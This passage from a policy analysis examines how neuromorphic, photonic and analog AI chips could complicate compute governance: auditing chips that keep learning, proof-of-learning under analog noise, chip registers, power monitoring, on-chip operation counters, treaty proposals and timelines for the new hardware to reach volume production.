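| Training compute | GPU records give the total | Records cover only the initial training |
| Weights | Compare the chip's contents with the approved file | Take regular snapshots |
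| Training data | The developer has the original records | The device must log what it learned from |

For a frozen model, the auditor's main extra task is to test the converted version. Conversion can greatly reduce accuracy if the network runs for only a few time steps, so an approval should specify the number of time steps and the firing threshold as well as the weight file.

A chip that keeps learning is a problem for auditors because its behaviour can change after they test it. Its weight updates are inherently hard to record or reproduce only if they are analog, although Kashif and colleagues describe the difficulty as general. The owner of a digital chip can copy out its weights. At one byte each, Hala Point's 128 billion synapses would fill 128 gigabytes, so hourly snapshots would take about 3 terabytes a day. A sensor chip with a million synapses would need a megabyte per snapshot.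 If the device also logs its inputs and any random numbers it uses, an auditor can replay the learning on another chip.

Logging inputs raises serious privacy problems when they are medical readings or recordings of people nearby. A less intrusive option is to reset the device to its approved weights every night, which limits how far it can change between audits. This wouldn't work for some uses, since the point of learning may be to adapt to one patient over months.

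Kashif and colleagues propose a simpler monitor, the weight-change ratio, which is the number of changed weights divided by the total. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag when a weight changes. If 2,000 of a million weights change in an hour, the ratio is 0.2%, and a sudden rise could reveal tampering. The ratio takes little computation and reveals no private data, but it doesn't measure how large or important the changes are. Low-rank adaptation can give a language model a new behaviour by training additions equal to less than 1% of its weights, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model still behaves as it did when tested.

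The paper also suggests reporting energy per answer instead of counting operations. This figure would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of risk because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when it runs on less electricity.

European law allows for models that change after sale more than the paper implies. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to limit harmful feedback loops. Developers also have longer to prepare than they did when the paper appeared. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices now start in August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

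### Mortal computation

The deeper worry about analog chips arises from "mortal computation", which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022. In ordinary computing, any chip of the right type can run the same program, so a model survives when the machine breaks. Hinton suggested giving this up and having each analog device learn to use its own irregularities. Manufacturers could then tolerate much less precise hardware, which might be cheaper and use far less energy. But the weights would work only on the device that learned them, and the knowledge would be lost if it broke. To pass that knowledge on, the owner would have to train a second device to imitate the first one's answers.

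If a model works well only on its original chip, a thief who copied the weights would have little use for them. Recalling a dangerous model would also be easier, since there would be no perfect copies elsewhere.

Auditors would no longer be able to test one copy and apply the result to all the others, but they could still test a sample. If 300 devices chosen at random all pass, an auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch would fail. This is practical for a mass-produced sensor, but not for a large model that exists on only three machines.

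Repeating an evaluation is harder too, because noise varies from run to run and the weights drift. With the drift exponent of −0.05 used earlier, a phase-change device tested a day after programming loses another 16% of its conductance by day 30. An auditor who got a different score a month later would need to know whether the developer had changed the model or the memory had drifted. A useful test report would give the time since programming, the temperature and the date of the last calibration. Random variation between runs is more familiar, since language models normally choose their words partly at random and evaluators already repeat their tests.

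### Checking a training run by recomputation

Analog hardware causes the most trouble for proof-of-learning, a proposed way to verify a developer's account of a training run. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data used between saves. A verifier then repeats the training between a few pairs of consecutive saves and compares the results with the saved weights. In a version that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes, the chip also records a cryptographic hash of each set of saved weights, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The verifier could repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

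GPUs can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance. Analog chips need a much larger one. Suppose training moves a typical weight by 0.01% of its range per step, always in the same direction, and each write adds a random error of 0.5%. After 100 steps, training has moved the weight by 1%, while the random errors add up to about 5% (0.5% times the square root of 100). The verifier couldn't tell from that weight alone whether any training had taken place.

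The random errors largely average out across a million weights, so the verifier could still confirm that the weights had moved in the expected direction overall. Ruling out a small amount of undeclared training hidden in the noise would be much harder. A neutral cluster wouldn't help with weights that suit only one device, unless it had a very accurate digital model of that device.

Digital logging solves part of the verification problem. Analog training usually needs a precise digital copy of each weight to add up small changes, so the developer can save and hash that copy. The verifier then has to allow for noise only in the calculated changes. Calibration helps with copying and testing. The manufacturer measures each chip's errors and corrects for them so that one weight file works on many chips. Lightmatter's processor has run ordinary models without retraining.

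Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid mortal computation. A company with millions of users needs thousands of interchangeable copies of its model, and it can't let a chip failure destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Mortal models are therefore most likely to appear in small, cheap devices, where they matter least for compute governance.

### Registers, inspections and signals from outside

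All these checks assume that the developer cooperates at least a little. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The paper sorts 20 possible hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Several of the most relevant would need changes to work on new kinds of chip.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What new hardware changes |
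|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Inspectors must test unfamiliar chips |
| Power and heat monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Efficient sites are less conspicuous |
| Recognising training from activity data | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Software needs examples from the new chips |
| Chip register | Near-term | More factories could make the chips |
| Location checks | Near-term | Little, if the chip has a secure digital circuit |
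| On-chip operation counter | Needs research | The counter must measure something else |
| Proof-of-learning | Needs research | Analog noise requires more tolerance |

A chip register gives every advanced chip an identity and tracks it from factory to disposal. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes a register practical. The register could include NorthPole, a 12-nanometre chip, but a 40-nanometre analog memory chip could come from many other plants. Analog chips could be hard to disguise, however, because the tiny manufacturing differences that make a model hard to copy can also serve as a fingerprint.

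An inspector can look up the speed of a familiar GPU, but would have to open an unfamiliar photonic module to learn how many wavelengths it uses. Running a standard task on the machine would be more reliable than reading its label. The EU's AI Office now has the power to carry out inspections, according to Mondaq, but it would need staff who could run such a test.

Activity data can reveal training without an inspection. In one study that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Some of those signals would be missing on a chip that stores its weights beside its arithmetic circuits, because it would send little data to or from external memory. A photonic processor's lasers and heaters may also draw almost the same power whether it is working or idle, which would hide the power pattern of a training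 run. Nobody has published how often power monitoring alone misclassifies other computing as AI training.

### From 100 megawatts to 10

The 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs is a good test case for power monitoring. At 16 bits it can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If training runs at 30% of that rate, the site passes the EU threshold in 2.4 days and the American one in 24 days.

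Now suppose new hardware does the same work on a tenth of the power. The site draws 10 megawatts and still passes the EU threshold in 2.4 days. It remains detectable because it uses as much electricity as roughly 8,000 American homes and gives off nearly all of it as heat. But many ordinary data centres and factories use that much power, so an agency would have far more sites to check.

The agency could also misjudge a site it had already found. If it assumed that the 10 megawatts powered GPUs, it would put the site's speed at a tenth of the real figure and conclude that the site needed 24 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The agency could use electricity records to correct this only if it also knew which chips were inside, so power monitoring would depend much more on registers and inspections.

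A tenfold saving for a whole site is a demanding assumption. If chips ten times as efficient replaced the equipment that used half of a 100-megawatt site's power, the site would still draw 55 megawatts. Measured photonic hardware falls far short of that saving. To match the Rubin site's listed speed, Lightmatter's processors alone would draw between 97 and 195 megawatts, depending on how the company counted operations, excluding the rest of the site.

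If chips became ten times as efficient, a leading developer would probably keep using 100 megawatts and do ten times as much work, so its site would remain easy to find. A smaller site that did the same work as today with less power matters more for a treaty, because a government that wanted to break the treaty in secret would have a strong reason to choose it.

### Meters on the chip

An operation counter inside the chip would remove the need to estimate its computation from its power use. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. Stronger proposals add security circuits that count the work a chip does and stop the chip when a digitally signed allowance runs out.

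One design that Ansari describes gives a chip 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. The total of up to 400 million transistors is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion but would be 17% of Loihi 2's. A small neuromorphic chip would therefore have to use far fewer blocks and would lose some of the protection that comes from having many.

The counter would also need a different unit. On a spiking chip, it could count each spike and multiply by the number of connections the spike reaches. On a photonic processor, it could count conversions, since every 1,000 inputs entering a 1,000 × 1,000 core lead to a million MACs. The converters would also be the natural place to put an off-switch, because no transistor controls the light on its way through the optics. But if the optics and electronics are separate chips, an owner with enough skill might replace the governed electronics and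 keep the optics. That would be much harder with a GPU, where the same die does the counting and the arithmetic.

Ansari argues that security can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost companies more than compliance and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a government tampers with its own chips. That standard suits unusual hardware well, because inspectors can compare a suspect device with a sealed reference sample even if they don't fully understand how it works. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

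### Treaty proposals

Ansari describes the 20 mechanisms without naming any neuromorphic, photonic or analog chips, and usually uses the H100 as the example. The treaty proposals the paper reviews seem to share this focus. One would create a non-proliferation agreement for "state-of-the-art AI chips", and another would rely on offline licences, chip registers and caps on floating-point operations. As Ansari describes them, neither mentions other kinds of hardware. The first could cover a new chip if the parties agreed that it was state of the art, but a cap on floating-point operations would raise the same questions as the EU threshold about how to count computation done with light or spikes.

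According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU has backed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, despite American resistance. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, which has 20 other signatories. If such a body ever verifies compute, its members could agree to declare every large machine that trains or runs AI models, whatever type of chip it uses, and let inspectors measure its speed on a common task. That would be simpler than listing every new type of chip in advance, and failing to declare a machine would be a violation even if nobody had yet agreed how to count its operations.

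## How soon the hardware could matter, and what would follow

Governments need a rough date for when each kind of new hardware could affect the supply of compute, so that they know how long they have to write counting rules and train inspectors. Developers' announcements are a poor guide, because a company may ship its first chip years before anyone can buy enough of them to have that effect.

### Turning a laboratory result into a date

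A new chip has to get through five stages before it matters. The durations below are rough assumptions.

| Stage | Evidence that a project has passed it | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Outsiders have measured a complete machine, including converters and memory | 2–5 years |
| Repeatable manufacture | Several batches of wafers give a steady share of working chips | 1–3 years |
| Software | Customers can run standard models without the developer's help | 1–3 years, alongside manufacture |
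| Customer trials | Customers measure a saving on their own work and order more | 1–2 years |
| Volume | Suppliers can deliver tens of thousands of chips a year | 2–4 years |

The five stages take 6 to 14 years in total, so a laboratory result from December 2026 would reach volume production between late 2032 and late 2040. A chip that already has a working prototype needs 4 to 9 years. Many projects fail along the way. If a project has a 70% chance of getting through each stage, it has only a 17% chance of getting through all five, so a forecast date is incomplete without a probability of success.

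Martin Trefzer, who researches brain-inspired systems at the University of York, told a UK parliamentary hearing in June that a viable prototype takes two to five years once a team has an idea and partners (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He defined the long term as 10 years or more. Sergei Turitsyn, director of the Aston Institute of Photonic Technologies, expected optical accelerators in data centres within three to five years. Eiman Kanjo, who fits AI models into tiny devices at Nottingham Trent University, thought the technology might not be ready in 10 or even 20 years.

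These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Turitsyn was predicting when the first accelerators would work beside GPUs, which could happen long before volume production. Kanjo disclaimed expertise in photonics and analog chips, but Kanjo's team simulates analog hardware on digital chips because it can't get hold of a real analog device.

### Where current projects stand

| Project | Stage in December 2026 | Next date |
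|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged optical links | Early volume | Already shipping |
| BrainChip Akida and Innatera Pulsar | On sale for sensors and small devices | None needed |
| Q.ANT's photonic processors | Customer trials | Commercial systems in the second half of 2027 |
| IBM NorthPole | Working prototype | No plan to sell |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Research | None |
| Neurophos T100 | Building a proof of concept | No shipping before 2028 |
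| Unconventional AI's oscillators | Software simulation | Thousandfold efficiency gain by about 2030 |

Q.ANT has got further than the other makers of photonic processors for AI, though it hasn't finished the earlier stages. In software, Q.ANT says an outside firm, Daisytuner, has compiled an object-detection model for the chip straight from PyTorch, a standard AI framework. Manufacturing looks weaker, because the chips still come from a pilot line. *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* reports that the company says it could accept an order for 100,000 processors but isn't sure its suppliers could keep up. The article adds that the chips use a 90-nanometre process, which many factories have, but fewer factories could make them than this suggests, because the chips contain lithium and most chip factories don't allow it near their transistors.

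Astera and ServerNews both say that systems combining Q.ANT's two latest processors are due in the second half of 2027. Even an order for 100,000 processors would be small by industry standards. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the *AI chips* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

Neurophos's first year of production would add little to world supply, even if every chip met its target. Jacobs reports that the company expects to make thousands of chips at first, not tens of thousands. It has raised $110 million, partly to build its proof of concept. At the projected 4-bit speed, 5,000 T100s would have the same total processing performance as about 600,000 NVIDIA H100s. Broadcom's shipments in that one quarter were equivalent to 2 million H100s, and the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter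 is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Photonic processors took about nine years to go from a laboratory demonstration to a working package that computes accurately. The 2016 demonstration handled the equivalent of a 4 × 4 matrix. Two of its researchers, Yichen Shen and Nicholas Harris, later founded Lightelligence and Lightmatter, respectively. Lightelligence released its 64 × 64 PACE processor in 2021, and Lightmatter described its processor with four 128 × 128 cores in 2025. Lightmatter now focuses mainly on optical links, which data centres already buy and which need no new AI software.

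IBM also took nine years to get from TrueNorth in 2014 to NorthPole in 2023, and it abandoned spiking in between. Intel released Loihi in 2017, Loihi 2 in 2021 and Hala Point in 2024, and still treats the line as research. In 2024 Intel expressed hope for commercial products, but too vaguely for anyone to judge whether they are late.

Q.ANT does give dates, so its record is easier to check.

| What Q.ANT announced | When | What followed |
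|---|---|---|
| Its first commercial product | November 2024 | First commercial customer named in May 2026 |
| Second-generation shipments in the first half of 2026 | November 2025 | Installed at a German supercomputing centre by March 2026 |
| Launch at the cloud company IONOS later in 2026 | May 2026 | Pilot under way in November 2026 |

*Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor* (Optics and Photonics News) reported the 2024 launch, and Q.ANT promised the second-generation shipments a year later. Q.ANT (2026) announced IONOS as its first commercial customer. The company has kept its recent delivery dates, but it has used "commercial" to describe a product launch, a cloud pilot and a system due in 2027. An analyst should ask who has paid for the chips and whether those buyers have ordered more.

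Q.ANT's efficiency figure has also stayed the same despite a reported improvement in its chips. In 2024 the company promised a 30-fold gain over conventional chips. Its second generation used a sixth of the first generation's energy on typical work in tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, according to Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026). If the first generation had a 30-fold advantage, the second should have an advantage of about 180-fold over the same chips. But the company still advertised up to 30-fold in May, and in June it called the figure a target for the photonic circuit. The original claim was probably a projection.

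### A lead that shrinks before launch

GPUs keep improving while a rival is in development. If a new chip has a lead of L₀ over today's GPUs, and GPUs improve by a factor of g each year, the lead left after t years is:

L = L₀ / gᵗ

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so g is 1.4. If a new chip is promised in four years with ten times the efficiency of today's leading chips, its lead on arrival would be 10/1.4⁴, or 2.6 times. The sentence in the source that gives the 40% figure also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. The two figures can't both be right, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years.

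| Basis for the estimate | Yearly gain | What is left of a tenfold lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 40% a year | 1.40 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.7 years | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) to B200 (2024), about threefold per watt | 1.32 | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 2.0 |

The NVIDIA chips fit the slower rate better, so an analyst could reasonably use a lead of 2.6 to 3.6 times for energy. Buyers may care more about cost, where the lead shrinks faster. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year for growth in performance per dollar, which would leave a lead of 1.3 to 2.9 times.

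Delay shrinks a new chip's lead. If conventional chips improve 40% a year, a tenfold lead over today's chips would fall to about 2.6 times in four years and 1.3 times in six. Neurophos's claimed tenfold lead over Rubin would be about fivefold by late 2028, even if the chip performs as claimed.

The performance that neuromorphic and photonic chips must match may be rising even faster for running models. Epoch AI's chip page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work because newer systems have better memory and links as well as faster arithmetic.

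Two things could slow the shrinkage. Part of the GPUs' past gain came from storing numbers in fewer bits, and Epoch AI thinks that formats of 4 to 8 bits leave little or no room for further gains from this. The new technology can also improve quickly while it is young, as Q.ANT's sixfold energy saving between generations suggests. The formula applies to a fixed promise, so it doesn't account for a company releasing better chips.

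### Scale, software and AI-assisted design

The incumbents can also spread the expense of a new design over far more units than a start-up can, since the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Software is the other obstacle. Peddie considers it the main one, and Turitsyn listed it among the immediate ones. A company that adopts a photonic processor has to adapt its programs, check that lower precision hasn't damaged the results, and change how it runs its servers.

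NVIDIA can also buy competing technology. According to Peddie, it acquired Groq's technology, which keeps a model's weights in fast on-chip memory, and added it to the Vera Rubin system as a coprocessor. Peddie expects this to delay the memory problem by three to five years, and thinks power shortages will then make photonic processors economically necessary.

That last step is doubtful. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, points out that energy costs little compared with the chips, so operators who can afford the hardware can probably find the power. The company then called xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, helped by gas turbines. Efficiency matters most at sites that can't get more electricity at any reasonable price.

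AI tools could shorten a new chip's path to market, but only by speeding up design and programming. Suppose a chip needs ten years, four for design and software and six for fabrication, trials and new factory capacity. If AI tools cut the four years to one, the chip would arrive after seven. However, GPU designers have the same tools. If the tools raised GPUs' yearly improvement from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold, a newcomer's lead would shrink 27-fold in seven years, almost as much as the 29-fold loss over ten years at the old rate. Newcomers have the most to gain from faster programming, because NVIDIA already has the software they lack. An AI system that could reliably move any model to an unfamiliar chip would remove much of NVIDIA's protection from competitors.

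### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Total compute | Concentration of supply | Sudden capability gain | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power devices only | Almost unchanged in data centres | Unchanged | Very unlikely | Small savings, spread over many devices |
| Helper beside GPUs | Modest increase | Unchanged, with new dependence on lasers or special wafers | Small | Perhaps a third less per site |
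| Replacement for running models | GPUs become free for training | Lower, if older factories can make the chips | About half a year of growth at once | Much less per answer |
| Replacement for training | Large increase | Could spread, or pass to one new firm | A year of growth or more | Much less per operation, but probably more operations |

**Low-power devices only.** Trefzer argues that neuromorphic chips will be useful first in sensors and wearables, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Energy Efficient Computing* calls these the most likely commercial uses. Trefzer's example is a hearing aid that learns from the sounds around its wearer. Growing sales of such products, with no orders for neuromorphic chips from data centres, would support this forecast. The benefits are longer battery life and better privacy, since recordings need not leave the device. But Trefzer conceded that nobody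 can later audit data that was never stored. Caterina Doglioni, a physicist at the University of Manchester, added that making all these devices also takes energy.

Turitsyn, Peddie, Q.ANT and Neurophos all expect photonic processors to assist GPUs, at least at first. In *Written Evidence Submitted by the Institute of Photonics, University of Strathclyde*, Strain, Hurtado and colleagues also see a role for photonics in specialised coprocessors but reject the idea of a single near-term solution. The best evidence would be a repeat order from a customer that had measured the energy use of whole servers running its own workloads. Nobody has published such evidence yet. According to Jon Peddie Research, Q.ANT's chief executive acknowledged that the return on investment from running language models on its chips remains elusive.

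Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, which limits how much energy more efficient chips could save. If Q.ANT's simulated four- to fivefold saving applied to all of the GPUs' power, the site would use 30% to 32% less, before counting any saving on cooling. Governance would hardly change, because the operator would still need GPUs and a large building.

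Peddie sees photonics as the more direct long-term challenger to GPUs for running models and dismisses neuromorphic chips, arguing that none runs Llama-class models efficiently. IBM's tests on a model with 8 billion weights suggest that this dismissal is a little too sweeping, though the whole system's energy use wasn't impressive. To show that either technology was close to replacing GPUs, a developer would have to serve a model with hundreds of billions of weights without GPUs, using less energy per token than the newest GPU system at the same quality.

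A chip that can't train models could still speed up training by freeing GPUs from inference. Suppose inference takes 60% of a developer's computing, in line with Google's energy figures. If new chips took over all of it, the developer would have 2.5 times as much GPU capacity for training and research. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so this would be worth about seven months of growth. Cheaper inference would also let existing models reason for longer and let developers run more copies. These gains could come without a new training run, so a training-compute threshold would not capture them.

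**Replacement for training** has the weakest support and would have the largest consequences. The main evidence is the 2% gain in speed that Wang, Müller and colleagues found in the largest network they timed. The evidence would be convincing if a developer trained a language model with several billion weights entirely on new hardware, matched the quality of a GPU-trained one, and then repeated the result at ten times the size.

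A tenfold fall in the cost of training would be worth about 17 months of growth at the current rate, and a thousandfold fall more than four years. A developer that got such chips first could pull far ahead before regulators noticed. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, which would slow the developer down unless the chips fitted into existing servers. Chips that did fit would also let universities and smaller countries train models they can't afford today, which is a benefit but also a problem for anyone who relies on controlling compute.

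### Would total energy use fall?

Doglioni warned the committee of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency increases use so much that the savings disappear. AI's recent history fits this pattern, as Ostrovsky finds that growth in models and demand has outweighed the savings from better hardware and software.

Greater efficiency would still delay the growth in electricity demand. The computing capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and its energy efficiency 1.4-fold, so the electrical power that new chips need grows about 1.8-fold. If every new chip became ten times as efficient and demand for computing didn't react, the power needed for new chips would take about four years to return to its old level. It would take less time if the efficiency gain caused demand to rise strongly.

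The timing of any energy saving matters as much as its size. Buziuk, a policy researcher who wrote to the committee, cites a forecast that data centres in Great Britain will use 20 to 41 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, up from 7.6 in 2024. A chip that reached volume production in 2033 could affect only the last two years of that growth.

### Public programmes

Britain is funding this hardware and also examining whether it will work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Scaling Compute in 2024 with £42 million, aiming to cut the hardware cost of AI training at least a thousandfold. GPUs would take about 17 years to improve that much at their current rate of 49% a year. At a hearing summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), MPs heard that ARIA deliberately makes long-term, unfashionable bets, including on energy-efficient compute. The thousandfold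 figure is therefore a target for risky research and shouldn't go into a forecast.

A second programme is less ambitious. NeuroSYNC's *Written Evidence Submitted by the UK Multidisciplinary Centre for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a centre that began work in 2025 with public funding, seven universities and 22 outside partners. Turitsyn, its director, told MPs that the centre was preparing a road map for industry and policymakers.

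The parliamentary inquiry grew out of pitches by researchers. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Low-energy computing* page, MPs want to know how realistic the hoped-for energy savings are and when breakthroughs might come. Several witnesses said that Britain is strong in research but weak in turning it into products. Strain and colleagues want a national centre where companies can design, package and test complete systems. Turitsyn supported shared facilities but warned that governments tend to pay for a building and then lose interest. Turitsyn suggested judging such facilities by how many small companies and outside research groups use them.

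Public buyers can also help. Q.ANT installed its early systems at the publicly funded supercomputing centres in Munich and Jülich, which gave the company demanding users before it had a commercial customer.

### What governments could do now

The cheapest option is to review a few indicators every year. The useful ones are repeat orders, independent measurements of whole machines, support in standard software, factory capacity, and the largest model trained without conventional chips. Funding rounds and peak speeds are much less informative. Customer trials and the growth to volume production together take perhaps three to six years, so a government that noticed successful trials would usually have some warning. It would have less if a state or a large company developed the chip in secret.

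Better measurement would make those indicators worth watching. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Harri Renney* uses megajoules per million tokens, a unit that works for any kind of chip, but fair comparisons also need a fixed standard of answer quality. Intel's Loihi 2 used about 0.4 megajoules per million tokens and IBM's 84-card NorthPole system used about 1, but the model on Loihi 2 was 22 times smaller than NorthPole's and answered little better than chance. A public laboratory could buy new chips, run the same models on them and on current GPUs, and publish the results. It could also lend the chips to researchers like Kanjo who can't get any.

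The assumptions need checking too. The committee's chair said that the UK government had revised its estimate of data-centre emissions from 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to 123 million. Doglioni said that the original error came from assuming the electricity would be very clean, and that academics could easily have spotted it.

Whether to build safeguards into the chips early is harder to judge. Ansari cites estimates that developing and widely deploying them would take 5.5 to 8 years in total, so a government that waited for successful customer trials would probably start too late. But starting now would burden small companies that already struggle to finish a product, and the government might design meters for chips that never reach the market.

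The sensible compromise is to tie safeguards to public funding and the size of the prototype. A funder such as ARIA could require any large prototype it pays for to include a secure identity and a documented way to count the computation it performs, both of which can be built into the digital control circuits. A sensor chip would need neither. Engineers would have tested the basic parts of these safeguards by the time a chip reached customers, and a government could decide whether to make them compulsory once it had measurements of what the chip can do.
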